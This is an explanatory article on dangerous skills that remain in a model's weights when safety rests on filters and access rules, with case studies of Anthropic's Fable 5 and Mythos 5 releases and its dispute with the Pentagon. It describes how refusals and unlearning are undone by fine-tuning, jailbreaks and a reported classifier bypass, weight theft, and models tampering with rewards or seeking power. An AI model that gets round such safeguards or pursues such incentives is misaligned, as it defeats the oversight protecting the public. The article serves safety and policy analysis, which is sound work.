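# Dangerous capability that stays in a model's weights when safety depends on deployment limits

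## What the weights hold, and what limits around them do

A latent capability is a skill that an AI model's weights can produce but that the deployed system does not show. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run the model and retrain it. Developers of the most capable models rely for much of their safety on limits around the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, rules about who may have access, and restrictions on which tools the model gets. These limits do not change the weights, so the skill can still be used if someone else obtains the weights or the developer changes its policy. A developer could instead train the model so that it never learns the skill. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much that would help and what its downsides would be.

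A model is different from the product that uses it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped to write, gives the example of GPT-5 and ChatGPT. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

### How a skill gets into the weights

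A model is a network of simple units in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training gradually adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes.

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers don't choose the resulting skills one by one, so a model whose examples include virology papers may become better at helping with harmful biology even if nobody intended it. Knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

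Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small amount of data. A developer may use it to help a model read radiological images more accurately, or to shape its behavior by having people rate its answers and training it to answer more like the highly rated ones. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is a form of fine-tuning that shapes behavior.

Reinforcement learning can also build new skills. The developer sets a task, the model attempts it, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the final result, often after many steps. A model's horizon is the length of the chain of steps it trains on or can complete.

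*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) shows how much this method can put into a small model. The researchers trained an open model with 14 billion weights on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and rewarded only outcomes. The model led AppWorld's leaderboard when they submitted the paper. They conclude that, for a well-defined domain, some abilities that other developers supply with elaborate software around a model can move into the weights. AppWorld is a standardised environment, so the result may not carry over to messier work, though the same recipe also improved software repair. Ninety tasks is very little data, so a skill left out of a model may not stay out.

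Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is cheaper still. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. Because distillation copies from a stronger model, it spreads skills without going beyond what the strongest models can already do.

At deployment, the developer builds a system around the model. A scaffold is the software (tools, memory, loops) that lets the model work through many steps. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The developer also decides the system's affordances, meaning what it can do in the world, such as browse, run code or act without approval.

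*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, defines a system's absolute capabilities as everything it could do given any affordances, and its contextual capabilities as what it can do right now with the affordances it has. A trained model in cold storage has no contextual ability to chat, but its absolute ability to do so is unchanged. Adding affordances expands a system's contextual capabilities and leaves its absolute capabilities constant. In these terms, a latent capability is an absolute capability that the deployed system does not show. Elicitation is the attempt to bring out the most a model can do, so that testers can measure its latent capabilities.

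### Where a limit can sit

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* sorts safeguards into three groups: those inside the model, those in the scaffold around it, and procedures such as checks on customers. Safeguards inside the model are hard to separate from it. This grouping is too coarse for latent capability, because it puts a model that has learned to refuse together with one that never learned the skill. The classification below separates these two cases and combines scaffold and procedure, since both stay behind when the weights leave the developer's control.

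| Where the limit sits | Examples | Effect on the skill | What a holder of the weights must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the weights (deployment limits) | Classifiers, monitoring, access rules, missing tools, caps on autonomy, terms of use | None | Run the weights without the limit |
| In the weights, as a suppressed behaviour | Refusal training, much "unlearning" | The skill stays, and the model seldom shows it | Bring the skill back out, for instance by fine-tuning |
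| In the weights, as an absence (training-side limits) | Filtered training data, tasks or rewards left out | The model learns the skill badly or not at all | Teach the skill |

Refusal training does not limit what a model learns, even though it takes place during training. Sharkey and colleagues treat the polite refusals of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, as a propensity, meaning a tendency to show one behaviour over another. Users got round those refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts written for that purpose, which showed that the model could still produce what it usually declined to. Unlearning, which fine-tunes a finished model to remove a particular ability, has so far mostly suppressed the ability instead. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a few dozen training examples can undo current methods of this kind in minutes.

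### The argument

The case against relying on deployment limits runs as follows.

1. Training puts a skill into a model's weights.
2. Deployment limits sit outside the weights.
3. Three events can part the weights from those limits: someone steals the weights, the developer publishes them, or the developer changes its policy, by choice or under pressure.
4. Whoever runs the weights afterwards chooses the affordances.
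5. So a skill that only deployment limits held back can come free.

The steps follow from one another, and most of the dispute is about how well each describes real systems. The claim that a skill is in the weights is only partly true of agents. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a model that cannot mount cyberattacks by itself, with a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every request) containing the manual of an attack tool. The system as a whole may be dangerous even though the model alone is not. A thief who copies only the weights of such a system gets less than the full product, and how much less depends on how hard the scaffold is to rebuild. The AppWorld result suggests that some of what scaffolds supply will be in the weights as developers train more on outcomes.

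The three events also differ in who gains access and whether the developer can undo them. Theft gives a copy to somebody who does not answer to the developer's customers, lawyers or regulators. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a thief could also strip out the safeguards trained into the model and redistribute the unconstrained version at scale. Publication makes the model open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A change of policy leaves the weights where they were and may lift the limits for only one customer, and the developer can reverse it.

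Strictly, the argument applies to deployment limits and not to refusal training, because refusals are in the weights and go with them. In practice, refusals seem to add little protection once an outsider can retrain the model, and classifiers add none. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) likewise describes guard models as useful at deployment but unable to stop anyone from changing the weights.

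### Limits that travel

A training-side limit uses the choice of data, tasks or rewards to restrict what a model learns. The argument for it is that a skill missing from the weights is missing from every copy, so no thief, downloader or new policy can switch off the limit. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute consider training-data curation and audits with full access to the model the two most important techniques for open-weight models.

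But even a limit built into the weights can be easy to undo. Casper and colleagues argue that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can at most make the work onerous. They also doubt that filtering training data works equally well everywhere. It seems to work better when developers remove whole fields of science than when they target narrow topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity. It is an open question whether filtering can work for skills that defenders also need, especially hacking, and whether a model can assemble a dangerous skill from harmless material that passed the filter.

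*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that even proof that released weights contain no information about a forbidden subject would not guarantee that an attacker needs many rounds of training to teach it. Two models can hold the same information and respond very differently to further training. The researchers rescaled some internal numbers of a model trained on filtered data. Within 293 training updates, its accuracy on the training examples was 69.3%, about the same as the 68.9% of an unfiltered model that had not been rescaled. With little effort, the same kind of change could also make an unfiltered model appear as resistant as a filtered one. Accuracy on training examples measures how fast a model fits what it sees, which doesn't show that it could do harm with it. Still, the result means that measured resistance may reflect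 how the model's internal numbers are scaled, and only partly what the model doesn't know.

The line between a suppressed skill and an absent one is therefore less sharp than it looks in the table. An attacker cares how much data, computing power and expertise it takes to bring back a skill, whether a limit suppressed it or left it out. A skill left out by a badly made training-side limit could be easier to restore than one that was suppressed well.

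### The cheapest way to a capability

Even a high cost of restoring protects nobody if the attacker can go elsewhere. Write *W* for the cost of getting the weights, *R* for the cost of restoring the skill, and *A* for the cost of using or training another model that has the skill. The actor's cheapest way to the capability then costs

$$C = \min(W + R,\; A).$$

A training-side limit raises *R*, say from *R*₀ to *R*₁. If *W* + *R*₀ is already at least *A*, the actor was going to use another model anyway, so the limit has no effect on that actor. Otherwise it raises *C* by the smaller of *R*₁ − *R*₀ and *A* − (*W* + *R*₀), because the actor would switch to the other model once *W* + *R* exceeded *A*.

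The figures in the next table are invented. In both cases, a developer publishes a model's weights, so *W* is zero, and chooses between refusal training alone and leaving the skill out of training.

| Invented case | *R* with refusal training only | *R* with the skill left out | *A* | *C* with refusal training only | *C* with the skill left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model is easy to get | $1,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | $1,000 | $300,000 |
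| A rival has published an equally skilled model | $1,000 | $400,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Where the cheapest alternative costs $300,000, leaving the skill out makes the capability 300 times as expensive as removing refusals for $1,000. Restoring the skill would cost $400,000, so the attacker would turn to the alternative first. If a rival has published a model whose refusals also cost $1,000 to remove, leaving the skill out doesn't raise the attacker's cost, however well the developer does it. Even without such a rival, it would only triple the attacker's cost if restoring the skill turned out to cost $3,000 instead of $400,000.

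Suppose stealing closed weights costs $5 million, again an invented number, and the alternative costs $300,000. A sensible attacker would choose the alternative, so a training-side limit adds nothing on the day of release. It becomes useful if *W* falls because the weights leak or the developer decides to publish them, which would turn the case into the one in the table's first row. The limit is a kind of insurance, and its value depends on how likely one thinks a leak or publication is.

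In a policy change, the actor is the developer or a customer who can pressure it, and *W* is zero from the start. Lifting a deployment limit costs almost nothing, while restoring a skill that training left out requires a training run. The developer may well be able to afford one, but it takes time, and somebody has to decide to do it.

Dollars are a rough measure for this test when expertise is the scarce resource, and a cost that stops an individual will not stop a state. The test also depends on *A*, which other developers set. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar measure called marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that increments that look acceptable one at a time can add up to a large total. In the second row of the table, each developer could truthfully say that leaving the skill out would have achieved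 nothing, given what the other had published, although it would have achieved a great deal if both had done so.

### Whether to restrict training too

The test assumes that someone wants the capability. Some people who want limits in training worry more about what the model itself might do in pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. They propose that developers limit the deployed system's autonomy and also restrict training, using short horizons and no rewards for outcomes. *MONA*, a proposal for training on short horizons, gives part of the reasoning. A model has fewer ways to tamper with its reward and less scope to affect the world in a single action, while rewards for distant outcomes strengthen its incentive to gather power or resources along the way.

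Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that the law should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They think tests on such agents are unlikely to uncover dangerous tendencies, and a regulator who cannot rely on tests has little reason to wait for deployment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, breaks agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. They argue that removing any one of these should prevent most kinds of loss of control, but they propose both removing goal-directedness through training and sharply cutting affordances.

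The limit on training needs limits on use as well, because a user could repeatedly ask a model without goals what an agent would do next, carry out the answers with an outside scaffold, and so have an agent after all. The group concedes this. Bengio (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argues formally that a model trained to estimate probabilities need not become an agent, but he also cautions that others may still build the predictor into an agentic system. Once the developer no longer controls the weights, the limits on use are gone.

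Others would restrict only deployment. Osogami (2025), in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, wants rules to depend on how autonomously a system operates, and considers measures based on training compute insufficient. Deployment limits also have practical advantages. A developer can loosen a classifier for a hospital, tighten it for the public, and repair a mistake within days, whereas Casper and colleagues note that a data-filtering fault may show up only at the end of a long training run. If the worry is theft, money might be better spent on protecting the weights. *AI Security Priorities* includes a proposal for fixed-function hardware that would hold them behind a narrow interface.

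The most serious objection to rewarding steps instead of results is the loss of useful ability. Without rewards for outcomes, a developer may need a much larger model to do the same work, and a larger model brings risks of its own. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, a critique of this method, the writer suspects that the loss could be almost total, leaving an advanced AI that "just plain can't do anything of significance". He adds that this judgement rests on his own picture of what advanced AI will look like, and might not hold for language models.

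## One model under two sets of limits: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Since June 2026, Anthropic has sold one set of weights as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has filters on dangerous subjects. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those filters off, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. Anthropic tests the model both ways and publishes both sets of scores, whereas outsiders usually have to guess what a model could do without its deployment limits.

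### Mythos Preview and the vetted defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, and said it did not plan to release it to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in that software. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's description of the programme, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

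Anthropic attributes this hacking skill to the model's general strength in programming and reasoning. If that is right, the company could not have kept the skill out without weakening abilities that customers pay for, although it has tried leaving hacking tasks out of the training of some models in Opus, its next class down. It limited who could use Mythos Preview. Before a wider release, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards on an Opus model that posed less risk.

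The group of vetted users grew by about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to the list of announcements in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The public release came on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement. Mythos 5 was better at hacking than Mythos Preview, scoring 78% on the ExploitBench hacking benchmark compared with 69%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic was willing to release a stronger model because it now trusted its filters.

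### How Fable's limits work

Fable's classifiers cover three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a classifier flags a request, it goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the user is notified. Anthropic argued in its launch post that a reply from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal. The cybersecurity classifiers cover writing exploits and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a target or moving between machines. At launch, the classifiers flagged most biology and chemistry requests.

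Safe and dangerous requests are hard to separate because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. A request to find vulnerabilities is ambiguous, while a request to build a chain of exploits is harmful. Fable's classifiers block both, along with a band of probably benign requests that Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

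The margin catches some harmful requests that a more exact classifier would misjudge. It also makes many jailbreaks less useful, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests blocked out of caution and must get much further to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic most fears a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

Besides using classifiers, Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and analyses past usage for patterns of misuse. An attacker can spread an attack over many innocent-looking requests, which a filter that judges one exchange at a time may miss. For its analysis of past usage, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. It promised not to train new models on this data, and conceded that the retention rule had real drawbacks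 with customers.

One limit at launch was invisible to users. Anthropic said it would reduce Fable's effectiveness on some requests connected with developing competing models, using methods that included changing the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison, a software developer, believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. Whoever runs a model can make the same weights perform worse for particular users without telling them when it happens.

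### What the tests measured

Anthropic reported that the classifiers switch sessions to Opus 4.8 less than 5% of the time. This is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about viruses or exploits. The burden falls on people in a few professions, such as virologists, who could get very little use out of Fable 5 at launch.

Fable 5 made no progress on the company's offensive cyber tests. In those runs, the system blocked flagged requests instead of handing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the classifiers. The result therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that the filters recognise an attack when the user doesn't disguise it. In the product, Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests, and it scored 40% on ExploitBench. The hand-over therefore reduces the capability available to the user by perhaps half, before counting any filters on Opus itself.

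Other tests did include attempts to evade the safeguards. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. A bug bounty, in which Anthropic invited outsiders to break the safeguards, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial testing window. The institute's result is probably the better guide to what a capable attacker could do, since a state or a well-funded criminal group would have more time. Anthropic thinks it is likely impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and says it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

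### The order of 12 June

Three days after the release, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the government's concern.

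The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, producing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Under the previous section's cost comparison, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new because the alternative was already so easy to use.

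Nearly all of this detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to describe the bypass as minor. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* points out that Fable's safeguards were supposed to block that type of use. The bypass was therefore a failure of the safeguards, though Anthropic's evidence suggests it did little harm.

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the process set out in statute. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls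 on AI models and advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, when the government approved access for a set of US organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work.

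The company also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would account for how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. On 26 June, OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

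The weights did not change during these nineteen days. On the morning of 12 June anyone could use Fable 5, and by that night nobody outside Anthropic could use either product. The difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is permission, which either the developer or a government can change within a day. Access can also widen just as quickly. On 9 June the organisations in Project Glasswing moved to a stronger model with its cyber safeguards off because Anthropic's list entitled them to it. Refining a limit takes longer than switching one on or off. The new cyber classifier took about two weeks, and a revision of the biology filter took several weeks.

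### Who gets which version

Both columns of this table describe access to the same class of model, and in each row from 9 June onward they describe access to the same weights.

| From (2026) | The public | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | No access | Mythos Preview, for Glasswing partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, for existing Mythos Preview users |
| 12 June | No access | No access |
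| 26 June | No access | Mythos 5, for a set of US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, with wider access under discussion with the government |
| 7 August | Fable 5, with most everyday health and biology questions allowed | No change |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with searches for software vulnerabilities allowed | Mythos 5.1, at first for US organisations only |
| 6 October | No change | Mythos 5.1, by application, in three tiers for security work |
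| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, by application, for security and life sciences |

Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter after release. It had launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because its assessments indicated that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and a more exact filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It later rewrote the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the handing over of biology-related requests to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. People can now ask Fable to interpret lab results or explain symptoms. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular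 design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unusable for professional drug development.

The change in cybersecurity is more striking. In June, the government's order followed a report that users could get Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. From 1 September, the release date given in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic let every user of Fable 5.1 do this. It still redirected exploit writing, penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to test its defences) and scans of compiled programs to Opus models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* puts the resulting drop in interruptions from the cyber safeguards at about 60% per session for programmers who use the company's coding tool. The model had become more capable since June, but the classifier's new setting allowed what had earlier been reported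 as a bypass.

Anthropic also loosened its data retention rule because business customers disliked it. The company is building a system that stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud, and until it is ready, eligible business customers may use Fable 5.1 with no retention. For Mythos 5.2, 30 days remains the default, though eligible customers in the security programme who already had an exemption can keep it. Some customers therefore have a weaker layer of defence for now.

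Trusted-access programmes decide who gets the model with fewer filters. The October version of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. The Glasswing organisations move into Specialized Access. Independent researchers and maintainers of open-source software can apply for Defense Access, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*. The company's usage policy still applies in every tier. *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes security specialists as accepting closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. A parallel Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, does the same for biologists.

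In April, OpenAI planned to open its cyber tools to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams, when only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In both cases, a private company decides which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in the industry.

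Anthropic has also tried sharing the skill without giving direct access to the model. Since 21 August, business customers have been able to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The user never prompts Mythos and so cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs through direct access, and that risk is much lower when users can receive only a patch or an alert. In the previous section's terms, this product cuts affordances on the user's side, since the user can trigger only one kind of task.

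### The case for this design

One training run serves both the public and defenders, who get the full skill. The filters seem to reduce performance on ordinary work only slightly. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in more than 95% of sessions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Some of the safety testing can also serve both products, since findings about how the underlying model behaves apply to each. A developer that left the skill out of the public model would need a second model for defenders or have to leave them without one.

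Much of this knowledge is also dangerous or useful depending on who asks for it. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on the toxic parts of snake venom. Someone choosing training data cannot tell a vaccine researcher from a weapons maker, because neither has used the model yet, but a verification programme can at least try to distinguish them.

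Speed is another advantage, and Anthropic answered the Amazon report within about two weeks. Classifiers can also improve with use. Between June and September, Anthropic made Fable's filters more precise in biology and cybersecurity. Its further testing, including work by outside organisations, found no critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1.

The claim that defenders gain from early access has weaker support so far. Anthropic meant Project Glasswing to give them time to repair flaws before similar models reached attackers. Defenders found many flaws, but the slow part of the work is now checking, disclosing and repairing them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Early access is less useful if defenders cannot use the extra time to make repairs. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the programme had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

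The defence works only if every request reaches the model through computers that run the limits. The classifiers, the hand-over to Opus, traffic storage and user verification all operate on Anthropic's systems or those of the cloud companies through which it also sells the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so someone who copied them would have Mythos 5, with only its refusal training left to undo. In the notation of the previous section, *R* is close to zero for this model. The protection depends almost entirely on *W*, the cost of getting the weights, and on how soon a comparable model becomes available elsewhere.

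In April, Anthropic expected skills like those of Mythos Preview to spread before long, and by early July the Chinese security company 360 had announced a tool that it described as equivalent. If such claims hold up, the weights of any one model need protecting only for a limited time, but each new version restarts that period. On CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking skill, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2, about ten weeks later, scored 76.3%, so someone who stole the weights in December would get a considerably more capable model than someone who stole them in September.

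The defence also depends on Anthropic being willing and able to keep the limits. In June a government used its power over the company to narrow access. A government that is also a customer might want wider access.

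## When a customer demands the limits be lifted: the Pentagon and Anthropic

By the time Anthropic released Fable 5, it was in court over a customer's demand for wider access. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for anything the law allows. Anthropic would not permit two uses, and in late February 2026 the government cut the company off from federal work. The dispute concerned the third way a restricted skill can become available, when a developer changes its policy under pressure, and involved no theft or publication of weights.

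### The ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, and that July it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. In the autumn the two sides discussed a new deployment, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that neither side disputed.

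On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to lift the company's restrictions. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label typically applied to adversaries such as China, and stop it from working with the department's partners and other agencies. Or Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies to put defence contracts first, to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one labelled Claude a security risk and the other treated it as essential to national security.

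Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the contract in dispute. A penalty that large could be too much even for a company that can afford to lose one customer.

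Even so, the Pentagon kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close".

Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, written on the day the government dropped Anthropic. More than 100 Google employees asked the company's chief scientist for similar limits on military use of its Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

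### Who should set military limits

The government's main argument is about accountability, since voters elect the people who command the armed forces and write the laws that bind them, but do not elect software suppliers. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

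The Pentagon also thought the two bans were unnecessary. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Michael raised a practical worry, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. That would work poorly in the middle of an operation. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

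Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current AI is not reliable enough for them. On surveillance, he argued that AI can combine harmless-looking public data, such as location records and browsing history, into a detailed picture of any citizen's life, and that existing law was not written with this in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made the same point at a hearing in May, saying that the government can simply not buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs.

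The dispute depends largely on whether "lawful" is a good enough limit. If the law already forbids both uses and always will, the bans barely restrict the Pentagon and protect almost nobody. They matter where the law doesn't cover a use, or where it changes. Amodei's case is stronger on surveillance, where he could point to a gap in the law, than on weapons, where the objection weakens as models become more reliable. The accountability argument is a good reason for the government to choose a different supplier, but a much weaker reason to punish one that declines to sell.

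### Where the two bans sat

Claude Gov had fewer safeguards than the commercial version of Claude. Its monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the risk scores it recorded. The two bans were in the usage policy, which Judge Lin called "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see the department's prompts.

Fortune described the limits differently in February, as both contract terms and safeguards built into the Claude models. Both accounts may be right, because some of Claude's refusal training probably carries over to Claude Gov. But refusals could not have done much to enforce the limits. A model can refuse only what it recognises as prohibited, and a request to summarise a batch of location records may not reveal whose records they are or why someone wants them.

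When refusals did affect a government customer, Anthropic relaxed them voluntarily. In 2025 the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

### What the threatened order could have required

Hegseth carried out his other threat, so no court ruled on how far the Defense Production Act would reach. The most modest order under the Act would have required Anthropic to provide the existing Claude Gov without the two bans. This would have taken no engineering. The model was already running on systems that Anthropic could not reach, so the Pentagon could have used it for any task the model did not refuse as soon as the terms changed.

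A more demanding order would have required Anthropic to supply an unrestricted version of the model, retrained so that it no longer refused. The government would probably have found this harder to defend in court, because it would have made the company build a product it has never sold rather than deliver its existing one on different terms. The retraining is not technically hard, since outsiders can remove refusals with a little fine-tuning and the developer has better data, more staff and the original training code. The new version would then have gone through the tests that cloud providers and the Pentagon run on every Claude model before deployment.

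The government could also have demanded a skill that the model lacked. Anthropic would then have had to find or make training data and use far more computing power, and the result would have been uncertain.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
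|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: left it in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| What counts as a risk | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

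In California, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a chance to respond before it acted. She struck down the designation, along with Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which the government admitted had no basis in law. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

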